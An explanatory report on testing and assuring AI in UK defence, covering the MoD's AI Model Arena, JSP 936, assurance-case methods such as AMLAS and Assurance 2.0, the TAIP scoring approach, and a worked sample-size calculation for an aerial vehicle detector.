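The AI Model Arena produces test results directly. The Defence AI Centre built it with a government investment fund for national security technology and Advai, a British AI testing company. *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the Arena went live in March 2026.

Customers in the forces choose a task, such as finding objects in images, and Advai works with them to design the tests. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model takes the same tests, as Advai (2025) explains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* lists performance, reliability, robustness and security as the properties the platform measures. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once, and its evaluations are based on defence requirements, including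 JSP 936.

A competition in September 2026 shows how this works. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, for swarms of autonomous drones flying over land. Its *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* gave suppliers from 16 September to 11 October to show how well their models detected military objects. Those who got through would spend the second half of October working with military users on increasingly representative data. A third stage, for rapid development, is due in early 2027. The ministry promised to judge models on how they perform "rather than on written proposals alone".

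Testing every model on the same images is a clear improvement on comparing brochures, because suppliers can choose flattering data for their own tests. The buyer learns which model did best on those images and can study how the others failed.

The winning score will often overstate the model's true detection rate, though. Suppose 100 models all have a true detection rate of 90 per cent, and each is tested on 200 images of vehicles. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one model scored 95 per cent or more by luck would be slightly better than even. Real models tend to miss the same difficult images, which weakens the effect without removing it. Feedback can add to the problem. The ministry promises suppliers comments that will help them improve, and a supplier that returns to the same test set may fit its model to the test. Evaluators can guard against both problems by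 testing the winner again on images they have kept back.

Even an accurate score covers only the model. The drone's processor may be slower than the test computer, its camera may shake, and a false detection by one drone may spread through the swarm. The model is part of a larger platform, the drone, and of a network of systems, the swarm. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI in either setting is hard to test through contests of this kind.

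The UK Ministry of Defence is inconsistent about how much an Arena result shows. It presents the Arena as a way to pick promising models before "the more comprehensive testing associated with pre-deployment stages". Later in the same announcement, it says the approach will ultimately give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. Only the first description fits what the platform does. A good result justifies a field trial, but a risk owner who treated it as a substitute for one would be approving a drone that nobody had tested as a complete system.

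### Who can do the checking

Karner and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, did their research between August and October 2025 with support from Imperial College London. They reviewed official guidance, interviewed 15 people from government and industry, and drew on focus groups with both. They found large differences between three kinds of organisation.

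| | National security | Defence | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI assurance | "Generally done well", according to one interviewee | "Pockets of excellence" in assessing technology generally, but AI assurance is "nascent" | Varies between forces; often at an early stage |
| Who does the work | Mostly the agencies' own staff, with outside tools for a few specialist tests | A mixture; several interviewees called outside providers "critical" | Outside testers for routine work, such as the accuracy of facial recognition |
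| Main difficulty | Knowledge can stay inside one organisation | Fragmented governance, too few experts and limited secure computing | No standard approach, and reliance on a few firms that already have clearance |

The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were hardly any assurance firms to hire, and they had the skills to build their own process. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published Bailo, its software for storing models and their model cards. Each card goes through a technical review and then a policy review. Defence is much larger and has a long history of testing dangerous equipment, but it has less expertise in AI. One interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

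The favourable assessment of national security came from a government participant, and outsiders can't check it. The finding that defence lacks experts is much better supported, because the ministry's own senior officers reported the same shortage.

Assurance firms need information about the data and the intended use to tailor their tests, but defence organisations often can't share it. Karner and colleagues also report that many firms concentrate on the most advanced models, while the forces need help with a much wider range of systems. Official guidance is too general for a firm to know which criteria to apply. Short contracts make it risky to develop a new service, especially for a small company that may not keep the rights to its own tool.

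Buyers have no certificate to help them tell good firms from bad ones, and some don't know what evidence they could ask for. Some assume that anything the government buys has already been through assurance. Others distrust outside testers or need staff with security clearance, which leaves fewer candidates. They rely on their own staff or a familiar firm, so new firms get little chance to build a record that would persuade other buyers. In policing, interviewees feared depending on the same few suppliers for both AI and assurance.

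Karner and colleagues wanted to find ways to grow this market, and some of their interviewees sell into it, so their case for outside assurance warrants some caution. The interviewees disagreed about cost. Some expected outside testing to be cheaper than building laboratories, while others preferred internal processes they regarded as free.

One government interviewee described a promising division of labour in which the government would set the criteria and thresholds, contractors would test against them, and the government would then validate the system with its own testers or another firm. JSP 936 leaves the first step open, and until someone in government sets the criteria and thresholds, contractors have nothing definite to test against.

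### Eight difficulties and an ideal end state

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) is a structured review of the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936, and it groups the practical challenges into eight areas. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability to apply it.

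Deciding what testing is adequate is a problem well beyond defence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of British and European rules for AI in public services, finds that the rules call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The study used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. It compared the model's results across eight configurations, with human labels, and across five repeats under the same conditions. Each comparison tests something different. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer in all five repeats, so consistent results aren't necessarily accurate. Any one of these comparisons would satisfy a rule that requires only "testing".

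The gearbox software shows why the other three areas are hard. If engineers retrain it every few months, somebody has to track which results belong to which version and decide which tests to repeat. A team can manage this evidence badly even when every individual test was sound.

Human-AI interaction needs its own tests. At the error rates in the earlier example, about five out of six warnings are false alarms. Mechanics who have opened five sound gearboxes in a row may take the sixth warning less seriously. The fleet would then become less safe even though the software's detection rate stayed the same, and the developers would notice only if they tested the mechanics and the software together.

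Ethics also requires choices that measurement alone cannot settle. Tests can show how many more innocent people the camera at a base will flag if engineers tune it to catch more intruders, but someone with authority has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable and then defend the decision to the people it affects.

The UK Ministry of Defence can answer much of this criticism because the cover note to its *JSP 936 Part 1* had already described the directive as an ideal end state. By that standard, an unfinished handbook and a shortage of experts after two years do not breach the directive.

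This is a fair defence of a long-term programme, but a weaker one for any particular system. A squadron that receives new software this year will use it under this year's arrangements, whatever the ministry hopes to have in place later. A team can use the tailoring clause, but managing the extra risk requires the same scarce experts. The ministry has also not published a date for reaching the end state or a measure of how far it still has to go. The annual statements could provide that measure if they included the same few counts each year, such as the number of projects at each risk rating and how many of them had independent testing.

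Outside critics were asking for more by October 2026. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) responds to a new government's increased ambitions for military AI. The public record supports the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards are weak, because the ministry hasn't published the results needed to judge them.

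### Evidence that allies could share

Suppose an ally flies the same helicopter and wants to use the British gearbox software without repeating all the tests. The ally may fly in desert conditions that the British tests didn't cover. The recordings, and therefore the model, may be classified. A British risk owner also decided what counted as a pass and how much confidence to require, so an ally with a lower tolerance for missed cracks would need the numbers behind that decision, and perhaps the recordings too, not just the pass result.

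A common standard could define what a pass means, though it wouldn't remove the desert or the classification rules. On 7 February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was meant to turn NATO's principles into checks, including quality controls, for industry and institutions across the alliance. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. As of early December 2026, NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard.

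In its description of the board's role, NATO says its own bodies will ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". Until then, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Member states "may choose" to use the board's toolkits. Even a finished standard might therefore leave Britain and its allies free to ignore each other's certificates.

NATO has a working procedure for approving the security of its systems. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reports that NATO's Security Accreditation Board has fully accredited the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that connects command systems. Security accreditation doesn't establish that the platform's AI gives reliable answers. The platform can run any AI model, and NATO plans to add more,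 so a certificate of reliability would have to specify which models it covered and lapse when someone replaced them.

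## Assurance cases that connect principles to evidence

An assurance case sets out the reasons for judging a system good enough, along with the evidence, so another assessor can check each step and point to any they doubt. An ally who receives only a certificate for the British gearbox software cannot see why the British thought it was good enough. Engineers already use assurance cases for safety. A public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion led the British offshore industry to adopt them formally, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

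### The parts of a case

An assurance case divides a top claim about a system into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The context specifies the version, use and surroundings that the top claim covers. The strategy explains why the sub-claims would together establish the claim above them. Assumptions are claims taken as true without support. Counter-evidence gives a reason to doubt the case, which specialists call a defeater.

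A short case for the gearbox software might look like this, with invented trial results:

- Top claim: version 3 of the software is safe enough to guide gearbox inspections.
  - Context: one type of helicopter, its present sensors, temperate airfields.
  - Assumption: mechanics also inspect every gearbox by hand each month.
  - Strategy: argue separately about detection, the mechanics' response and sensor failure.
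    - Sub-claim 1: the software flags at least 95 per cent of cracked gearboxes.
      - Evidence: it flagged 39 of 40 in recordings that its developers never saw.
      - Counter-evidence: software with a true rate of 90 per cent would do as well about one time in twelve.
    - Sub-claim 2: mechanics act on the warnings.
      - Evidence: in a trial, they opened 57 of 60 flagged gearboxes before the next flight.
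      - Counter-evidence: half the warnings in the trial were true, but only about one in six will be in service.
    - Sub-claim 3: the software reports that it has no valid reading when a sensor fails.
      - Evidence: it did so in all 30 tests with a loosened sensor.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such cases for the British defence research laboratory Dstl, distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, as both pieces of counter-evidence above do. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a second trial in which the software missed eight of 40 cracked gearboxes.

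The strategy also depends on the easily overlooked claim that the three sub-claims are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a side claim. They leave many side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but say that anyone writing a real case would have to justify them. A reviewer of the gearbox case could object that none of the three sub-claims covers tampering with the vibration data.

An assurance case can use other strategies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including arguments from comparison and from compliance with recognised standards. A British team uses comparison when it argues that its AI is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. The format can vary too. For example, researchers have proposed using a system card as the assurance case for AI that British security agencies buy.

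### AMLAS and the safety of a machine-learning component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development. It divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. Many of its examples concern a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing. Two Dstl staff were among the draft's reviewers.

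1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide which ones the component must help to meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. If the car has a second, conventional sensor system as a backup, the component may have less to prove.
2. Requirements. The team translates this into things it can measure in a model. The component must place a pedestrian within five pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in the expected range of light and whatever their pose. Experts then review these figures, or engineers simulate a car that meets them, to check that meeting them would be safe.
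3. Data. As under JSP 936, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with separate sets for development, testing and verification. The team also has to find and justify any gaps. This can be a large job. A system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations.
4. Learning. Developers train several candidate models, test them and choose one. They keep a log of their reasons.
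5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen. They look for realistic conditions that will break it, and must check every safety requirement in at least one way.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the car, test it in realistic scenarios and plan for its errors. They also monitor their assumptions. If the model is safe only in daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

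Each stage ends with a template argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. The completed arguments form the component's safety case. The team may have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data if the model fails verification in bright sunlight.

In the second stage, the team has to explain in writing why five pixels and 0.93 would keep pedestrians safe, so a reviewer can challenge the figures before anyone trains a model. This doesn't restore the lost trace between requirements and a trained model. The explanation still depends on expert judgement, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to the engineers responsible for the whole car.

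The sixth stage can make up for a weak model, but only if the model's errors don't tend to occur together. In one of the York examples, the car uses the majority result from several consecutive camera frames, because the model is sometimes wrong about a single frame. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. However, a pedestrian behind a parked van may be hidden in all five frames. The team would therefore need evidence about how errors cluster, as well as how common they are.

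The 2021 guidance is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. It suits the gearbox software and most image detectors much better than it suits a language model that drafts plans. It also covers only safety, so a team could complete all six stages for a system that gives one group all the benefits and another all the risks.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

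Porter and colleagues, also at York, replace the safety claim with a claim about ethics. In their pattern, the use of a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. It has five parts:

- Benefit. The team lists each group that gains, what it gains, how likely and how important the gain is, and how staff will check that it lasts. Passengers might get cheaper travel, and residents cleaner air.
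- Harm. The team does the same for risks, including loss of privacy, anxiety and lost income as well as injury. Human taxi drivers might lose their jobs.
- Autonomy. The team checks whether the system manipulates or misleads people, whether they have consented to it and whether they can stop it. It also checks whether the system responds to what matters to them. A woman travelling alone at night might not want her taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
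- Justice. The team asks whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.
- Transparency. The team gives people enough true, relevant and clear information to judge the other four parts.

The justice part handles trade-offs between those who benefit and those who bear the risk. The team starts with three tables showing each group's benefits, risks and loss of autonomy. It first looks for unacceptable combinations: a group that bears risk without any benefit, a group that gets only a minimal benefit and no compensation, or anyone who suffers an undue loss of autonomy. If the team can't remove such a combination by changing the system or how people use it, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the system should not be deployed.

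The team then checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, for example because disabled passengers can't use the taxis. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups negotiate over what remains. They keep checking their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts against each other, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept a compromise they find unpalatable. Agreement on the robo-taxis might depend on retraining for taxi drivers and on the council publishing air-quality figures. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part so that the most powerful group doesn't simply get its way.

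This procedure would change the decision about the camera that flags intruders at a military base. The camera protects soldiers, but people who live beside the fence risk being stopped by armed guards and may gain nothing. A calculation of total benefit could approve the camera because it protects so many soldiers. Under the York pattern, the base would first have to do something for the neighbours, such as having a guard look at each image before guards stop anyone.

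The pattern fits weapons badly. The target of an attack bears risk and gains nothing, so the first check, taken literally, would rule out every weapon. JSP 936 requires teams to assess effects on "targets of military action", but it doesn't give those targets a veto. A defence ministry could still use the pattern for its own personnel and for civilians, but for lawful targets it would need a separate argument based on the law of armed conflict.

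Two other gaps matter for defence. Responsibility is one of the British, American and NATO principles, but Porter and colleagues leave it to a separate argument. They also acknowledge that researchers haven't settled how to measure many of the non-physical harms, so a team can fill in every cell of the three tables and still have little evidence for some of the entries.

### Three phases for American defence

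The framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose for the Pentagon has a broader top claim than AMLAS. It covers both whether the system works as intended and whether its risks are acceptable, so a harmless system that does nothing useful would fail.

The first phase, preparing for assurance, has eight steps. Developers start an assurance plan, describe the military need and document the system, including its foreseeable misuse. They identify what is special about its AI components and divide the top claim into sub-claims. They then decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept or reject it, assign the work and write the rules for monitoring the system in service.

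Deciding what evidence is required first makes it harder to lower the standard later. If the gearbox team writes down that it needs a test on 59 cracked gearboxes with no misses, nobody can quietly accept 39 detections out of 40 because the release date is close.

In the second phase, establishing assurance, developers repeatedly plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, make improvements and check that the improvements worked. Assessments can be tests, surveys, inspections or simulations, and developers can reuse reports from existing safety and cybersecurity reviews. Reviewers then examine the case, and the phase ends when the people named in the plan accept it.

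In the third phase, staff maintain assurance by monitoring performance and operating conditions, controlling which version each unit runs, and investigating incidents. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a possible new risk.

The framework's flexibility is useful in a department that buys everything from office software to drones, but it leaves the most contentious decisions open. Kapusta and colleagues set no levels of acceptable risk or performance and assign no roles. They make developers responsible for setting the criteria others will use to express confidence in the system. A developer could therefore set lenient criteria for its own product, unless the department sets them itself or has an independent reviewer approve them.

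The second phase also has no step for stopping without acceptance. Developers are to repeat the loop until they obtain it, whereas JSP 936 at least states that some AI "must not be adopted". An American programme office would have to add its own rule for when to stop. Kapusta and colleagues accept that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework.

### Authors who want the answer to be yes

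The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the top claim and stop when they have enough. A gearbox team could report 39 detections out of 40 without thinking to test the software on a cold morning.

The main reply is to make authors search for reasons they might be wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for these reasons, known as defeaters, and the finished case has to record how the authors answered each one. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that someone also write a counter-case, the best available argument that the claim is false. They held two workshops to find defeaters in their own templates, with participants from the UK Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

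The people who write an assurance case can't resolve every doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0 they may instead reduce a doubt or present it as a residual risk, which someone must accept before the system goes into use. In the gearbox case, the risk owner could accept the chance that the result of 39 out of 40 was luck, but would have to do so openly.

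Authors can also raise doubts just for show. A team can express confidence by counting how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, it has resolved, such as nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A team could resolve nine trivial doubts and leave the one that matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how serious each doubt is and why the team dismissed it. Reviewers can then challenge those reasons, but the people looking for doubts are more likely to find serious problems if they don't need the system to be approved.

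### Two assessors and one case

Assessors can reach different verdicts on the same assurance case, even an honest one. This problem came up in workshop discussions for ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, which brought together people from industry, accident insurance and standards bodies. Adler and Klaes (2022) report in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the field lacks objective criteria for accepting a case. They note that an existing British framework for driverless vehicles covers how to assess a case but not what it needs to pass.

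A checklist would give more consistent results, and Adler and Klaes accept that it can be quicker and cheaper. They prefer assurance cases because the existing checklists don't suit machine learning. Industrial safety standards sort functions into levels and prescribe development techniques for each. At the most demanding level, a function may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Typical classification models are wrong once in every 10 to 1,000 times. Engineers therefore have to argue that the rest of the machine will keep people safe when the model is wrong, and that argument differs for each machine.

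Adler and Klaes cite a review of techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. It found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

Adler and Klaes instead propose a common structure for assurance cases about machine-learning models. Developers would have to show that they had reduced dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining failure rate met a target. Researchers were still studying whether these two claims could serve as objective criteria. The project also recommended places to try out assurance cases, support for writing standards, and closer collaboration between safety engineers and AI developers.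 People with deep experience of both fields are "extremely rare".

A written case at least shows where two assessors disagree. One might reject the gearbox software because 39 out of 40 is weak evidence, while another accepts it because monthly inspections will catch most missed cracks. They can then visit a few squadrons to check whether the inspections happen. A ministry could also give the same case to two assessors separately and compare their verdicts. Adler and Klaes report no such trial, so the workshops established that practitioners worry about disagreement, but not how common it is.

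### Keeping the case current

The example case covers only version 3 of the gearbox software, so it goes out of date when engineers release version 4. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment after major changes. Adler and Klaes also favour attaching measurements to individual claims and assumptions, so that teams can use data from service to detect when one stops being true. For the gearbox case, a simple measurement would be a monthly count of completed hand inspections.

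Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that people can't update assurance cases fast enough for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks and may exist for only seconds. They borrow an approach from cybersecurity, where tools continuously check whether defences are working. Managers state a claim. Staff divide it into objectives and risks, link each risk to tests, and set weights and minimum success rates. Each tool reports success or failure, and the system combines the resulting success rates into a weighted average for the whole claim.

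In the worked example, a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff is introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot and a chatbot called PolicyHelper. The firm's board claims that the two tools protect data and resist attacks.

| Risk | Test | Success rate | Weight within the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Sensitive files carry labels | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Data leak | Rules stop Copilot summarising sensitive files | 0.85 | 0.35 |
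| Data leak | Logs record interactions | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Data leak | Controls block unapproved AI tools | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the chatbot | It resists simulated attacks | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Attack on the chatbot | Live protection blocks abusive prompts | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Attack on the chatbot | Users need secure sign-in | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Protection against data leaks scores 0.85, above its minimum of 0.80, but resistance to attack scores 0.77 and fails. Data protection counts for 60 per cent of the total and resistance to attack for 40 per cent, so the overall score is 81.8 per cent. This is above the board's minimum of 80 per cent, and the result is "Green with Exceptions".

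### What pass or fail leaves out

The board claimed both data protection and resistance to attack. In an ordinary assurance case, the top claim would be unsupported if either sub-claim failed, but averaging lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. With scores of 100 per cent on every data-protection test, the overall result would have passed even if eight out of ten simulated attacks had succeeded.

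The method also does not account for how much evidence there is. In the example, the chatbot resisted seven of ten simulated attacks, which counts the same as resisting 7,000 of 10,000. With only ten attacks, its true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If the other scores stay the same, the overall result could then be anywhere from about 75 to 86 per cent, a range that includes the board's minimum. One more successful attack would have lowered the result to 79.8 per cent and changed the verdict.

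The result also depends on what the system passes up to the next level. Lupo and colleagues say in one passage that each branch's success or failure becomes the input to the level above, but their calculation uses the branches' success rates. If the data branch counted as one and the failed branch as zero, the overall score would be 60 per cent and the claim would fail, so the same tests would give a red light instead of a green one.

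Gradual decline is easy to miss too. Suppose five successive versions of the gearbox software detect 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95 per cent of the cracks in a fixed set of recordings. Each version meets the requirement, so the tool reports five passes. An engineer who saw the percentages would want to find the cause of the decline before releasing a sixth version.

Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide local failures and that their scores don't remove uncertainty. As a safeguard, they keep each failed branch visible, require staff to fix it, and leave the final decision to managers. This is much better than showing the board only an overall pass. But it only protects against failures that the system has recorded, because a branch that passes by luck isn't flagged for investigation.

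The system would preserve more of the evidence if it showed the number of tests and the range of plausible results beside each score, and required every essential sub-claim to pass separately. Lupo and colleagues suggest research into how to account for uncertainty when combining results. Faster reporting still can't create evidence about rare faults such as cracked gears.

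## A worked example of testing an aerial image detector

Many sub-claims in an assurance case need evidence from tests, and an auditor can check the design of those tests with a little arithmetic. The system and results in this example are invented. An air force drops food and medicine by parachute to civilians in a war zone. A crate that lands on a vehicle could kill the people inside, so a drone photographs the ground before each drop. Software divides the picture into 50 square tiles and marks every tile that appears to contain a vehicle. An analyst looks at the marked tiles and tells the aircrew whether the ground is clear.

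The air force makes 200 drops a year, and there is a vehicle on the ground before about one drop in 20. That comes to ten vehicles a year, or one for every 1,000 tiles. Software that missed 5 per cent of vehicles would miss one every two years on average. At 1 per cent, it would miss one every ten years. The air force can accept one miss every ten years but not one every two, so it sets the limit for missed vehicles at 1 per cent.

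### A claim for each principle

The project team writes down a claim for each of five principles before testing starts. Official lists group these principles differently. In the British list, safety and robustness fall mostly under reliability, transparency under understanding, fairness under bias and harm mitigation, and accountability under responsibility.

| Principle | Claim | Measure | Evidence | Threshold | Who signs |
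|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The software rarely misses a vehicle | Share of vehicles missed, in each operating condition | Images from flights that the developers never saw | Below 1 per cent in each condition, with 95 per cent confidence | Head of the verification team for the result; risk owner for the residual risk |
| Robustness | The software copes with poor images and deception, or warns the analyst | Miss rate as images get worse; share of unusable images that trigger a warning; success rate of deliberate attacks | Tests with graded damage to images; trials with nets, paint and decoys | A limit for each level of damage; warnings on at least 95 per cent of unusable images; no known attack left without a countermeasure | Heads of verification and security; risk owner |
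| Transparency | Analysts know when to distrust the marks | Gaps in the documents; analysts' scores in a short exam | Model card, record of data sources, exam papers | No gaps; every analyst passes before using the software | Chief analyst |
| Fairness | False alarms don't deprive some communities of supplies | False-alarm rate at each kind of site | 2,000 empty tiles from each kind of site | Below 3 per cent at each, with 95 per cent confidence | Ethics manager |
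| Accountability | Named people can approve, restrict and stop the software | Vacant roles; time taken to stop the software | Signed approvals, decision log, a stopping drill | No vacancies; marks off within one minute | The official who approves the system |

The fairness claim matters because an analyst who can't rule out a vehicle will cancel the drop. If the software often mistakes market stalls for trucks, towns will receive less food than farms. To meet the 3 per cent limit, the software may raise at most 47 false alarms on the 2,000 empty tiles from each kind of site.

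The risk owner, who must judge the evidence under JSP 936, signs for safety and robustness. This air force chose the other signatories and all the thresholds itself.

### How many images are enough

Suppose testers show the software 100 vehicles and it finds them all. Software with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would do the same 37 per cent of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The testers need to show it enough vehicles that software with a 1 per cent miss rate would rarely find them all.

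If p is the true miss rate, the chance of finding one vehicle is 1 − p. The chance of finding n vehicles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided each result is independent of the others. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The shortest sufficient run is therefore

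n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

For a miss rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 58.4, so the testers need 59 tests without a miss to support a claim that the rate is lower. For 1 per cent it gives 298.1, so they need 299, and for 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. Dividing three by the miss rate gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do mentally.

"95 per cent confidence" describes the test procedure. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent or more, a run of 299 without a miss would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this detector meets the limit. That probability would also depend on how good such detectors usually are.

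*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) uses the same formula to study how many American nuclear weapons need to be tested. A small stockpile needs fewer tests, because each weapon tested leaves one fewer in doubt. For 90 per cent confidence in 95 per cent reliability, engineers need 45 tests from a very large stockpile but only 37 from a stockpile of 100. The air force can't reduce its sample in this way because it will keep taking new photographs.

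Darby also covers runs with failures. Testers add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one they saw. With one miss allowed, the condition for a 1 per cent limit becomes

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one. A single miss raises the required number of images from 299 to 473, the smallest n that satisfies the condition.

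The testers have to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose they run 299 images, get one miss, and then add 174 more images in the hope of passing under the second plan. Software with a true miss rate of 1 per cent now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask for the dated test plan as well as the result.

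Good software can also fail a short test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent meets the limit, but it would process 299 images without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. A test of 2,000 images could allow up to 12 misses and still support the 1 per cent claim. The same detector would pass that test about 79 per cent of the time, so a supplier with a good product has reason to pay for the larger test.

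The air force drops supplies in daylight and at dusk, at four kinds of site: farmland, villages, towns and tented camps. That makes eight operating conditions, and JSP 936 requires tests across all the conditions in which a team will use its AI. If the team has to make a separate 1 per cent claim for each condition, it needs 2,392 images instead of 299.

Even 2,392 images may be too few, because weak software has eight chances to pass a test by chance. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent in every condition, the software would still pass at least one of the eight tests about a third of the time. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5 per cent, testers would need 505 images in each condition, or 4,040 in total. The air force sees only ten vehicles a year before its drops, so it would have to park vehicles on test sites and photograph them.

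### What an average hides

Suppose the testers instead collect whatever images they can get, each showing one vehicle.

| Light | Vehicles | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0 per cent |
| Dusk | 200 | 30 | 15.0 per cent |
| Total | 2,200 | 50 | 2.3 per cent |

The software missed about one vehicle in 44 overall, but nearly one in seven at dusk. The overall miss rate is low because only one image in 11 was taken at dusk, so a buyer who saw only that rate would underestimate how often the software misses vehicles at dusk. If aircrews made half their drops at dusk to avoid ground fire, the expected miss rate would be 8 per cent, with no change to the software.

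The daylight result does not support the 1 per cent claim either. Twenty misses in 2,000 is exactly 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. To support the claim, the software could have missed no more than 12.

Engineers call the expected mix of conditions the operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked at Dstl, include this profile in their measure of reliability, the probability that a model misclassifies a randomly chosen input. Their approach states the mix explicitly, so the air force can recalculate the miss rate when its flying hours change. A low overall miss rate can still hide poor performance in a rare but dangerous condition, so the team should also keep a separate limit for each condition.

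Real detectors have failed much more severely in poor light. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They added nine kinds of damage, including smoke, dust, rain, blur and low light, to two sets of clear daylight images, at three levels of severity. Including the undamaged images, they tested each detector under 28 conditions on each set, which gave 168 results.

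In rain, the detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their detections on one of the sets. In the worst low-light condition, which cut the light to about 4.5 per cent of its original level, none of the three detectors found anyone in either set. The researchers describe that level as dim dusk rather than darkness. Because the simulation might have been misleading, they also tested the detectors on 300 real drone images taken at night. The detectors found two of the 759 people in them.

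The objects to be detected were people, who are smaller than vehicles, so the air force can't assume its own software would fail in the same way. But it can copy the method cheaply, since Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who give a high school as their affiliation, ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

The air force should also copy their treatment of the confidence threshold, the score above which a detector marks an object. They set it once, using clear images, and did not change it afterwards. Testers who adjusted it for each condition would get better results than the crew would get in flight, because the crew can't retune the software during a mission.

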